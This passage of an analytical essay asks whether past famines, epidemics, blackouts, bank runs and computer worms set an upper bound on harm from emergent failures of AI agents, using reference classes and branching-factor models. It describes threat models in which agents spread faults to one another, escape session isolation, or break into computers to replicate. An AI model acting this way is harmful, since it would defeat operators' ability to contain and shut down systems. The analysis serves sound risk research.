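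Identifiable people decided to privatise quickly and to abandon the campaign against alcohol. But the deaths resulted from millions of separate responses to lost work, lost savings and cheap vodka, and did not require any official to refuse a specific request for help. In this respect, the post-Soviet crisis is closer to an emergent failure than the Bengal famine was after July 1943.

### What deaths in the millions do to the bound

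Any bound on deaths must be at least two or three million to cover the Bengal famine and the post-Soviet crisis, and other famines raise it further. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) gives 6.1 million deaths for the Indian famine of 1876–78, and estimates for China's famine of 1959–61 run from 15 to 43 million.

A defender of the upper-bound argument would want to exclude China's famine because it followed from the Great Leap Forward, a state programme to transform farming and industry. This rule is difficult to apply consistently, because ministers also refused ships to Bengal, officials ran Ireland's relief on too little money, and governments chose how fast to privatise. Excluding every case with an identifiable bad decision would leave almost no mass deaths in the record and put the bound close to zero. Including such cases as long as nobody intended the deaths would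 add China and put the bound at 15 million or more. The broader rule seems better for AI agents, because people will also decide how to deploy them and how to respond when something goes wrong.

The bound also depends on whether it is expressed as a number of deaths or a share of the population. The Irish famine killed about a million people, 12% of Ireland's population. The same share of the world's population today would be nearly a billion. A regional famine cannot kill more people than live in the region, so death counts from Bengal or Ireland are weak evidence of how many people a failure affecting many countries at once could kill. A bound of 12% of the world's population might hold, but it is too high to be reassuring.

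The best reply is that famines have become much less deadly. Ó Gráda notes that cheap transport, faster news, better medicine and international relief have made most recent famines small by historical standards, and a much-publicised one in Malawi in 2002 killed fewer than a thousand people. Using the nineteenth century as a guide may therefore exaggerate the danger. But relief has to come from somewhere the crisis hasn't reached. Relief also doesn't help much in a crisis like Russia's, which happened in an industrial country with hospitals, doctors and nearly universal literacy.

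Under Sen's formula, many people can also lose their food without a collapse in production. If AI agents took over much of the work that people now sell, *q* and *w* could both fall while harvests and total output grew. Wealthy governments could prevent hunger by giving people money or food, as the authorities in Bengal did for workers in Calcutta. Those authorities did much less for village labourers, whose work mattered less to the war.

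## Which past failures are comparable with failures of AI agents

Leaving China's famine of 1959–61 out of the record more than halves the bound on deaths, and the choice of which type of disaster to compare with AI agent failures changes it much more. The worst blackout killed few people, whereas the worst epidemic killed more than a quarter of humanity.

### One event, many classes

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* defines reference class forecasting as estimating the probability of an event from how often similar events have occurred in similar situations. It is difficult to decide which events count as similar, because any event belongs to many classes and the frequencies differ between them. For example, a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to two groups with different life expectancies, smokers and marathon runners.

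Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem troubles every theory of probability that offers real guidance, including theories that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He proposes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A runner who smokes has one chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no single chance independent of such conditions. Similarly, "the worst precedent" for an AI agent failure has no meaning until we specify which class of past failures to compare it with.

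The reference class problem is most severe for events that happen once, as the first large emergent failure of AI agents would. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how much estimates can vary with the choice of reference class. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the arrival of AI that surpasses human abilities, a more extreme event than most emergent agent failures. One class, species that met a newly capable competitor, gave a weighted average of a 6.69% chance of extinction over fifty years. Another, recognised threats to humanity such as asteroids and biological weapons, gave 0.005%. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1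 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

### Disasters that killed one person in a hundred

The simplest reference class includes every disaster above a certain size, whatever its cause. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, built one from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he divides each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He finds that eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. The events listed in his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, are six famines, three epidemics and two wars, none of them directly caused by a technology.

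Steinhardt then finds that, among disasters that killed at least 1% of people, the probability is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed. A disaster ten times as deadly is therefore about a tenth as likely, so one that kills 10% of humanity has a probability of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

The 2% comes from a count, but the 0.2% is an extrapolation, because none of the eleven events came close to killing 10%. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. The full list goes back to 230 BC and includes only two disasters that killed more than 10%, the plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9%) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27.2%). Two events in about 2,250 years is a rate of roughly 0.09% a year, less than half the fitted 0.2%.

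The counts are also uncertain. Steinhardt warns that many historical death tolls are guesswork and that earlier centuries probably look safer than they were because fewer records survive. China's famine of 1959–61 is not among the eleven, but it would be if it killed more than about 30 million people, a figure well within the range of estimates. Large catastrophes have become rarer since about 1960, but nobody knows whether that will last.

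The comparison also depends on the unit of time. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between 1 CE and 1900. If danger grows with economic activity, a historical rate per year understates the danger over the next few decades. He doubts that the data support this but has not tested it in detail.

### Seven classes and five features

A count of all disasters includes events that have little in common with a failure of AI agents. A closer comparison would select past failures by features that could affect how far a failure spreads. Large populations of agents would probably act within seconds, share a few underlying models and work in many sectors. In an emergent failure, nobody would have planned the harm. It is less certain whether people could stop the agents from outside.

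The table scores seven classes on these features. The scores are judgements, and someone else might assign several of them differently. The percentages of humanity killed come from Steinhardt's list.

| Class | No planner | Speed | Members alike | Links across sectors | Outsiders can stop it | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crashes | Yes | Minutes | Partly | Weak | Yes, by halting trade | About $1 trillion in share values, mostly regained the same day (United States, 2010) |
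| Banking crises | Yes | Days to years | Often, through similar assets | Strong | Usually, with public money | 143.4% of a year's output (Kuwait, 1982) |
| Blackouts | Yes | Seconds to hours | Partly | Strong | Yes, by isolating parts of the grid | Power cut to more than 600 million people (India, 2012) |
| Famines | Partly | Months to years | Partly | Strong | Yes, if relief arrives | 1.7% of humanity (Europe, 1315–17) |
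| Epidemics | Yes | Weeks to years | Yes, where nobody is immune | Strong | Partly | 27.2% of humanity (Black Death, 1346–53) |
| Wars | No | Months to years | No | Strong | Rarely | 4.6% of humanity (An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–63) |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | Mostly | Years to millennia | Yes, in lacking defences | Strong, through food webs | No | The whole species |

Scaled to today's world population of about 8.2 billion, the worst famine on the list would kill some 140 million people, the worst war 380 million and the Black Death 2.2 billion. The first three classes have killed few people directly. The bound on deaths therefore ranges from a small number to everybody alive, depending on which class is used.

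Of past failures, blackouts most resemble the likely failures of AI agents. Nobody plans them, they spread in seconds, and they disrupt water, transport and communications. This resemblance supports the claim that past crises put an upper bound on the harm from agents, because blackouts have been brief and rarely deadly. But engineers can isolate part of a power grid and restart it, so the comparison holds only if operators can do the same with agents.

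How much outsiders could do to stop the harm also separates the mild classes from the severe ones. They could do least about displaced species, medieval plague and war, which caused the largest losses. Seven rows scored by hand can't establish a rule, and hindsight may distort the scores, since a disaster that went on for years looks unstoppable because it lasted. Still, the pattern is a reason to give this feature more weight than the absence of a planner, on which the upper-bound argument relies.

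The fastest failures in the table did the least lasting harm, the opposite of what warnings about AI would suggest. This may be because fast failures end before they can do much damage. A simpler explanation is that engineers and regulators built safeguards into grids and exchanges because they knew how quickly those systems could fail. The record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

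### Narrowing the class to events without a culprit

Emergent agent failures have no planner by definition, so a defender may want to exclude events that had one. The next table applies this exclusion in stages to Steinhardt's eleven events.

| Class | Events since 1500 that killed 1% of humanity | Average gap | Deadliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 11 | About 50 years | Second World War, 3.1% |
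| Without wars | 9 | About 60 years | Influenza of 1918–20, 2.2% |
| Without wars or epidemics | 6 | About 90 years | Deccan famine in India, 1630–32, 1.4% |
| Only flash crashes, banking crises and blackouts | 0 | No events | None |

The first exclusion is reasonable because people in a war try to defeat whatever protects the other side, and accidents involve no such effort. But it assumes that failures of AI agents are like accidents in this respect. Hammond and colleagues' category of conflict covers agents with differing objectives, and capable agents in a conflict might well look for ways around safeguards.

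Excluding epidemics is harder to defend, since a virus, like a falling stock market, has no plan. Excluding them requires a further rule, perhaps that the event must arise from decisions. But a fault passed between agents through messages spreads much as an infection does, and agents running on the same model resemble a population without immunity. If epidemics stay in and the record includes the Middle Ages, removing every war leaves the overall bound at 27.2%.

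The last step would remove famines because officials' decisions made them worse. This would remove almost every mass death. It would also introduce a bias, because investigators examine the worst disasters most thoroughly, and thorough investigators find people to blame. Small failures can still be labeled "nobody's fault" because nobody investigated them. A rule based on blame therefore tends to exclude large events, whatever mechanism produced them.

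### Widening the class to inventions and competing species

A critic can instead treat AI agents as one more powerful invention. No invention has caused a disaster on Steinhardt's list, which seems to help the defender but doesn't prove that the chance of one is zero. Steinhardt also argues that a technology's novelty cannot move the estimate far above the base rate.

Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that starts with a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen half a disaster and half a safe outcome, and updates it with the historical record. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused human extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That is about 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.6% after eighty. His own estimates, which cover both single inventions and broad categories of them, range from 0.61% to 6.33%. He acknowledges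 that the results depend heavily on the starting assumption. This class therefore sets no limit on harm short of extinction, but its figures are only weak evidence that extinction is likely.

The class of competing species includes extinctions. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate. Among mammals weighing over a tonne, 79% died out. Steinhardt relies on a review by the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that humans were the main cause in many regions and that a changing climate contributed. The hunters wanted food and probably did not know they were driving species extinct.

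A fair comparison class would include every species that met a more capable newcomer, and many of those survived. Counting only the displaced species seems to remove the bound on harm, because an agent failure in that class could end humanity, but it leaves out the survivors. Losses among large mammals were 67% in Australia and its neighbouring islands but 5% in southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Steinhardt explains that most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. Extinction usually requires prey without defences and a predator that can live on something else.

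He thinks AI shares some of the dangerous properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, and could learn to coordinate in much larger groups than humans evolved to live in. He adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. This addition is his own judgement, with no historical frequency to support it.

The comparison with extinct species is relevant if agents compete with people for resources and can manage without them. It is a poor guide to a failure among purchasing agents that depend on human customers, electricity suppliers and repair crews. A critic who uses this comparison has to argue separately that agents will become independent of people, because past extinctions of mammals are not evidence that they will.

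### Precedents as proof that a mechanism is real

Past events can also show that something is possible, even if they differ in size from an AI disaster. The two pricing programs on Amazon showed that individually harmless rules can drive a price up without limit when they interact. The mammal extinctions showed that a species can destroy others while pursuing ordinary goals.

This use of precedent needs less evidence than the upper-bound argument does, because a single case is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but no number of cases can show by itself that nothing worse will happen. The $23 million price on Amazon did little harm because customers could ignore it. The same mechanism could do far more harm if it affected the price of electricity or insulin, and the Amazon case provides no upper bound on that harm.

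Precedents of this kind don't show how likely a disaster is, because a list of disasters leaves out the occasions when the same mechanism started and then died out. Someone who studied only successful invasive species would conclude that every introduced species spreads. A precedent also applies only if its mechanism is present in the new case. A critic who cites the Amazon prices must show that the agents in question react to one another's outputs and that nobody has limited what they can do.

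Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insights into AI risk but cannot justify a numerical probability of human extinction. Their objection has less force for smaller agent failures, such as a crash in one market, because these are much closer to events that have already happened.

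### Choosing a class on principle

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the accuracy of a forecast depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind past ones. They place coin tosses at one end of this spectrum, followed by car accidents, then political upheavals, with extinction from AI beyond all of these. By this standard, the absence of a culprit is a weak reason to group failures together, because it concerns only who is to blame afterwards. The speed of reactions, the similarity of a system's members and the ability to disconnect them are better grounds for comparison, because they affect how a failure grows.

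*Meta question here*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that grouping things by visible features helps if it also groups them by the hidden features that determine what happens next. A simple boundary protects forecasters from fooling themselves, because each added exception is a chance to remove an inconvenient case. The rule "no planner, except epidemics, and except famines that officials made worse" has two such exceptions.

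Someone choosing a reference class in good faith would decide which features define it before looking at the losses, and would include mild events and near misses alongside the famous disasters. They would also check whether bounds drawn from the class would have held in the past. As a rough check, the deadliest event on Steinhardt's list from 1500 to 1900 was an epidemic in Mexico that killed 1.7% of humanity in the 1540s. A bound set at that level in 1900 would have been exceeded twice by 1945, by the influenza of 1918–20 and the Second World War. A bound for famines alone, set at the 1.4% killed by the Deccan famine, would have held, or very nearly held if the highest estimates for China are right. The narrower class did better, perhaps because food production and transport were improving. If so, that improvement is a reason to trust it.

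For AI agents, such a procedure would probably start with blackouts and flash crashes, and would give a low upper bound on harm for agents that operators can disconnect. Agents that keep running and pass faults to one another after people try to shut them down would belong with epidemics, where the bound is too high to be reassuring. The same software could move from the first class to the second as businesses come to depend on it and switching it off becomes too disruptive.

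## Why past cascades stopped

The North American blackout of August 2003 spread from northern Ohio to New York and Ontario in about seven minutes, too fast for any operator to intervene, and then stopped without anyone deciding where it would end. Other cascades have also ended without a plan, and not only because people changed their behaviour. If the mechanisms that stopped these cascades would also act on AI agents, they would provide a reason, currently missing from the upper-bound argument, to expect the next cascade to stop before it exceeds the worst on record.

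### How the branching factor sets the size

Let *m* be the mean size of a cascade that starts with one failure. That failure causes *R* further failures on average, where *R* is the branching factor, and each of those starts a cascade whose mean size is also *m*. Therefore

*m* = 1 + *R* × *m*, which gives *m* = 1 / (1 − *R*).

The mean is 10 failures when *R* is 0.9 and 100 when *R* is 0.99, so a small error in measuring *R* near 1 can change the forecast tenfold. When *R* is 1 or more, the equation has no finite solution, and only the size of the system limits the mean.

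Many cascades still die out when *R* is above 1. If each failure causes a Poisson-distributed number of further failures with a mean of 2, about a fifth of cascades end after a few failures, while the rest reach roughly 80% of a large system. The branching model in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) also predicts that cascade sizes fall into two separate clusters when *R* exceeds 1.

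Engineers can estimate *R* from common small outages and use it to predict rare large ones. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) recommends the model partly for this reason. In records of power-line failures, *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) found an *R* of 0.28, which implies a mean of 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Only 0.7% of events reached ten or more outages. These results support the bound if *R* is the same on a bad day as on an ordinary one, but it may be higher on a bad day because grids are more fragile when their lines already carry heavy loads.

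A low *R* also does not guarantee a small loss, because the formula gives total failures per initial failure. If a single fault disables a million copies of an agent at once (a common shock), an *R* of 0.12 would bring the total to about 1.14 million failures.

### Fuel runs out

A cascade needs members that can still fail. If each failure would cause two others in an untouched system, each causes only one after half of the members have failed. Failures already under way still cause others after that point, so the cascade reaches about 80% of the system instead of 50%.

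Borrowed money fuels cascades in financial markets. Cryptocurrency traders borrow to enlarge their bets, and exchanges automatically sell a position when its losses threaten the loan. Those sales lower the price, which can force further sales. On 10 October 2025, the United States announced tariffs on Chinese goods, setting off the largest such event so far. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts liquidations at more than $19 billion within 24 hours.

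*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studies one exchange, Hyperliquid, which publishes every trade. Forced sales on its open market came to $644 million in the first half-hour and $733 million over about sixteen hours. The ratio of the two totals, 1.14, implies an *R* of about 0.12, and a separate estimate based on price movements stayed below 0.2. The selling ended quickly because a large shock hit the vulnerable positions almost at once and set off little chain reaction. The paper is a single-author preprint about one exchange, and it cannot measure how falling prices there forced sales elsewhere.

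For AI agents, the fuel is every agent that shares a flaw, and it can run out. In a simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each infected assistant infected fewer than one other once uninfected assistants became scarce. But copies can cheaply replace agents that fail, and resetting failed agents can also replenish the fuel if operators do not fix the flaw. In the model in *AgentWorm* (2026), reset agents can be reinfected, so the infection settles at a steady share of the population, which is about half when *R* is 2. A failure that spreads from finance into logistics also reaches more vulnerable agents. Exhaustion therefore limits a cascade only to the whole vulnerable population, which could be much larger than in any past cascade.

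### The system breaks into separate parts

The 2003 blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). At 16:05:57, an overloaded transmission line in Ohio shut down and its power shifted onto other lines. Relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault, detected the overloads as faults and disconnected those lines too. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

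The relays that spread the blackout also ended it. In about seven seconds from 16:10:38, they disconnected enough lines to separate the north-eastern United States and much of Ontario from the rest of the eastern grid. Areas to the south and west were mostly unaffected. Demand exceeded supply inside the separated region, and the region broke into smaller islands, most of which lost power. Most of New England kept its supply, as did an island in western New York supplied by hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St Lawrence. Engineers used that island to begin restoring the network. The power surges also weakened as they travelled, which helped to stop the blackout from spreading.

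Engineers had installed the relays to protect equipment, and the boundary of the blackout was a by-product of that protection. Software is less likely to limit failures this way because a message carrying a harmful instruction strains a network no more than a harmless one does, whereas an overloaded wire overheats.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether tools for evaluating agents keep separate sessions apart. With one tool's default settings, a program in one session could read data from another through a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving session from the network stopped this, and a different tool that gave each session its own network also blocked a direct connection. Even when sessions are separated, agents can affect one another through a shared market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that defences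 which isolate compromised agents cannot stop harm that spreads this way, since the agents passing it on are not compromised.

Operators could install automatic cut-offs for AI agents that work like the relays on a power grid. They would face the same trade-off as grid engineers, because a cut-off sensitive enough to stop a fast cascade may also disconnect healthy agents that other systems depend on.

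### Friction and delay

Suppose that a faulty agent passes on its fault *a* times an hour and that it takes *T* hours for someone to stop it. Then

*R* = *a* × *T*.

If the agent passes on the fault once every ten hours and an operator stops it after five hours, *R* is 0.5. If it passes on the fault every ten minutes and the operator still takes five hours, *R* is 30. Bringing *R* back to 0.5 would require stopping each faulty agent within five minutes.

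Past cascades often moved slowly enough for people to intervene. When a stock exchange closes overnight, banks and regulators have until morning to arrange loans, and a bank may be able to cancel a payment that doesn't settle until the next day. Slowness can also delay help, as the slow grain trade did during the Irish famine.

Delay alone may not keep a cascade small, because it limits the damage only if somebody uses the time to intervene. Code Red, a computer worm that spread in July 2001, had to wait for a reply from each computer it contacted, and the number of infected machines took 37 minutes to double. It still infected more than 359,000 machines, probably more than the much faster Slammer worm of 2003.

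Agents that work day and night and act in seconds would remove most of this friction. In the formula, automatic monitoring could offset this by shortening *T* as much as automation raises *a*. Agents that are always available also do not always respond to one another. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined discussions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts that attracted comments received an average of 5.57 direct replies, those replies received an average of 0.153 each, and the next layer 0.008. These were cascades of conversation, not failures, but they show that constant availability does not by itself push *R* above 1.

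### Buyers return

When an asset's price falls far enough below the value of its expected earnings, people with cash have a reason to buy. Their purchases slow the fall and so reduce forced sales. In the Flash Crash of 2010, buyers returned after a short pause in trading.

In October 2025, the exchange Hyperliquid had a backstop that took over failing positions in place of such buyers. Garcia Seuma found that it absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began. In the worst minute, it took $576 million of $641 million in forced sales. Those sales never reached the open market, where they would have pushed prices down further. But the exchange's rules required the backstop to buy, so this is weak evidence that buyers return voluntarily.

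Falling prices can stop a sell-off among AI agents only if some agents have money and disagree with the sellers. Agents running on one model may all decide to sell, while a varied population could include some that start buying again within seconds, sooner than people would. This mechanism also depends on open trade, which Bengal lacked in 1943. Failures outside markets, such as that of a hospital's records system, often involve no price that could fall and attract buyers.

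### Traffic that clogs its own channel

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Each infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first.

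About three minutes after the Slammer worm began spreading, infected machines were sending more than 55 million copies of it a second. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that growth then slowed because parts of the network ran out of capacity. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking its traffic, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections.

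The congestion was also the main source of Slammer's harm. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything, but airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working and an emergency call centre lost its data-entry terminals. A person wrote the worm, so someone was to blame for the harm, but the slowing of its growth by its own traffic did not depend on anyone planning it.

Agents might avoid this kind of congestion. Slammer wasted most of its traffic on addresses where nothing was vulnerable, whereas an AI assistant may already have a list of its user's contacts. A 2004 paper by four of the Slammer researchers, quoted in the blog post *The math behind Flash Worms*, simulated a worm with its targets chosen in advance. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds. A fault spreading among language-model agents would move more slowly, because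 each agent has to run a model to read one message and write the next. Computing capacity would probably run short before network capacity. If many businesses relied on the same model provider, that shortage would interrupt their ordinary work, much as Slammer's traffic disabled cash machines.

### Limits that would remain for AI agents

Even agents that copy themselves easily need processors, money and access. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. In each round, a fraction *μ* of the population drops out because the agents have used up their computing budgets, lost access or been shut down. A break-in succeeds with probability *p* and adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. The population grows when *R* = *κp*/*μ* is greater than 1.

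The number of agents does not affect *p* if they work alone, but *p* rises with their number if they share discoveries, so *R* can increase as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka illustrate this with invented figures in which 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to sustain their numbers. A group that size would shrink, while a group of more than about 463 would grow. A safety test on a small group could therefore miss the danger.

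Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold, and their model leaves out two limits on growth. They assume that computing power and stolen credentials never become scarce, and that defenders remove the same share of agents however many there are, though a larger population would probably attract more attention.

Outside the model, computing capacity limits how many agents can run, but not how much harm each one does, and it grows as companies build data centres. A spending cap stops an agent that has used up its owner's budget, but not one using somebody else's account. People can control access rights more easily, since an agent without permission to move money cannot lose it directly, but businesses have a reason to relax these restrictions as they give agents more work.

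Physical lead times are the hardest limit for software to get around. Agents could cancel every food delivery to a city in a second, but people would go hungry only as shops and kitchens emptied over the following days. This delay is the best argument against expecting a sudden disaster on the scale of a famine. The argument is weaker where software directly controls a dangerous process, as in a chemical plant. Lead times also slow recovery. For example, a large power transformer can take a year or more to replace.

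### Rescue is part of the record

Past losses do not show how well these mechanisms work on their own, because people often intervened. In the 2003 blackout, automatic equipment cut off more than 10,000 megawatts of demand in New York to keep the rest of the system running. In October 2025, losses exhausted the insurance funds of cryptocurrency exchanges. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes how several exchanges then closed other traders' positions by rule. Hyperliquid alone closed about $2 billion of positions this way in about five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

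The record of banking crises depends even more on rescue. Large-scale government intervention is part of Laeven and Valencia's usual test for a crisis, so most of the losses in their database come from banking systems that governments rescued. Without a rescue, the losses would usually have been larger, though a rescue can also make matters worse, as the release of scarce grain in Calcutta may have done in 1943. Using these losses as an upper bound for AI agents therefore assumes that someone will be able to rescue the next system in time.

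## How people's own adaptation limited past crises

In past crises, ordinary people as well as governments limited the harm, often by changing what they did without instructions. Shoppers avoided crowds, neighbours dug one another out of rubble, and pilots dealt with faults that never reached an accident report. This adaptation helps explain why harm might have an upper bound, because people often respond more strongly as the danger grows. But it depends on having people in the system, and AI agents would replace some of them.

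### Shoppers who stayed at home

In the spring of 2020, most American states ordered residents to stay at home because of COVID-19, and visits to businesses fell sharply at about the same time. The virus both frightened people and prompted the orders, so visits would have fallen around then even if the orders had no effect.

To separate the two, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location records from almost 45 million phones to count visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area whose residents travel to the same places for work, that were under different rules because they were on opposite sides of a county or state border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa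 never did. People on both sides faced much the same risk of infection, so a difference in visits between the two sides should reflect the order.

Visits fell by about 60% between early March and the low point in mid-April. The orders explain only about 7 percentage points of that fall. Without the border comparison, the orders' effect appeared about ten times as large in the same data.

Other patterns in the data suggest that fear reduced visits. Visits began to fall before most of the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more deaths. Busy shops lost a larger share of their customers than quiet shops in the same industry. When Goolsbee and Syverson repeated the analysis for the summer of 2020 and the following winter, they again found that orders changed visits by only 8 or 9%.

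The method may understate the effect of orders because it counts anything that affected both sides of a border as voluntary. If the order in Illinois alarmed people in Iowa, their caution would not count as an effect of the order. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it could not rule out that jobs began to disappear before the policies. The orders' true share may therefore be higher than 7 points, but orders alone cannot explain why people stayed away before the orders took effect.

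Caution of this kind lowers the branching factor, *R*. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and everybody cut their contacts by 60%, *R* would fall to 1 and the epidemic would stop growing. The real effect was smaller, since people also infect one another at home and at work. Fear also fades, and *R* rises again if people relax as deaths fall, so voluntary caution tends to hold an epidemic steady without ending it. Caution also emptied shops and restaurants, so it reduced deaths but increased economic harm.

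### Neighbours as rescuers

*Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) reviews four decades of research, including more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, and finds that panic is very rare in disasters, though films and news reports often show it. Frightened people usually search for relatives and help whoever is nearby. Survivors typically start rescue work before the worst is over, and they carry out more than 90% of rescues. Most people then turn to family and friends for food and shelter, and go to official relief organisations almost last.

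The sociologist Lee Clarke later also concluded, from five decades of disaster studies, that group panic is relatively rare. Almost everyone below the floors the planes hit in the World Trade Center survived, and Clarke told HealthDay that this was largely because people helped one another leave in an orderly way. According to Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths*, informal groups are often more likely than official teams to rescue people, partly because outside help takes time to arrive.

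Quarantelli warns against a romantic reading of this evidence. Neighbours can find someone under a collapsed house, but they cannot perform major surgery, restore electric power or test the water for pollution. His findings come mostly from disasters that disrupt a single community, and he considers much wider catastrophes different in kind. In a famine, for example, the neighbours are hungry too. Improvised help is therefore best documented in disasters much smaller than the worst case an upper bound must cover.

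### Operators who catch what procedures miss

People correct faults every day in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such systems always contain several faults and keep running anyway. Built-in safeguards stop most failures, and the people doing the work stop most of the rest. They may move staff to where they expect trouble, or keep a way to retreat if a plan goes wrong. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) similarly argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that work in health care usually goes right because people adjust what they do to conditions that no written procedure fully anticipates.

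*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an estimate that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. It puts the chance of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at about 2 in 10 million. Together, these figures imply about a million flights with a malfunction for every fatal accident. Most of those malfunctions would probably not have caused a crash even if the crew had done nothing, so the crews did not prevent a million accidents. But a study of accidents alone would leave out all the flights on which crews dealt with a malfunction and landed safely.

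Accident data suggest that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. Uber concluded from this that removing the humans would be an improvement, and when it planned a network of air taxis, it argued that operators would want full automation as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues reply that nobody can properly estimate how safe an automated aircraft will be without knowing what pilots now prevent. Their reply does not show that pilots prevent more accidents than they cause, and there are hardly any data to settle that question. Pilots and air traffic controllers described barriers to reporting the problems they handle well, because colleagues regard handling them as part of the job.

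### When self-protection spreads the harm

Adaptation can also make a crisis worse. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, which would fetch only $60 million in a hurried sale. If the depositors wait, the bank can repay everyone as borrowers repay their loans. If they all demand their money at once, the bank can pay out only $70 million, and the last depositors in the queue lose $30 million. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if the bank was sound beforehand. Queues once slowed this process, but many depositors can now withdraw money by phone.

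Hoarding, which may have worsened the Bengal famine, works similarly. A family that buys a month's supply of rice protects itself but raises the price for its neighbours.

In a slump, households that fear losing their income spend less, which lowers other people's income by the same amount. If people cut their spending by 50 cents for each dollar of income they lose, an initial cut of $1 lowers total spending by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = $2. This is the same sum as for a cascade with an *R* of 0.5.

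The main difference between helpful and harmful adaptation is its effect on other people. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution to the person who takes it, *b* the benefit to that person, and *e* the effect on everyone else. A self-interested person takes the precaution when

*b* > *c*,

but society as a whole gains from it when

*b* + *e* > *c*.

In an epidemic, *e* is positive because someone who avoids infection cannot pass it on. Each person's precautions help others, but people take too few precautions. Syverson makes this point in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth business school and sees it as a sound economic case for restrictions that go beyond voluntary precautions. In a bank run, *e* is negative because each withdrawal leaves less cash for the next depositor, and people withdraw too much.

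The sign of *e* can depend on the harm in question. Staying at home in 2020 protected other people from infection but cost restaurant workers their wages. Rules can also remove the incentive. Deposit insurance reduces *b* almost to zero because insured depositors gain little by withdrawing first, and they seldom run.

Quarantelli's account of the rare cases of panic fits the same pattern. Panic requires a sudden, direct threat in a confined space, a chance of escape through one's own actions, and no prospect of help from others. A fire in a crowded nightclub can meet all these conditions. A run on an uninsured bank meets most of them, with limited cash in place of limited exits.

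An AI agent that serves a single owner would weigh *b* against *c* and ignore *e*, as a self-interested person does. Whether its adaptation eased or worsened a crisis would therefore depend on the rules of the system it worked in.

### The correction that agents would remove

The main objection to relying on this evidence is the loss of human correction. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* applies the objection to whole institutions, but it also applies to ordinary jobs. When agents take over a process, the people who used to notice problems no longer see the work.

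Suppose that each failure in a payments office would cause five more if nobody intervened, and that the staff catch nine in ten of these. Then

*R* = 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5,

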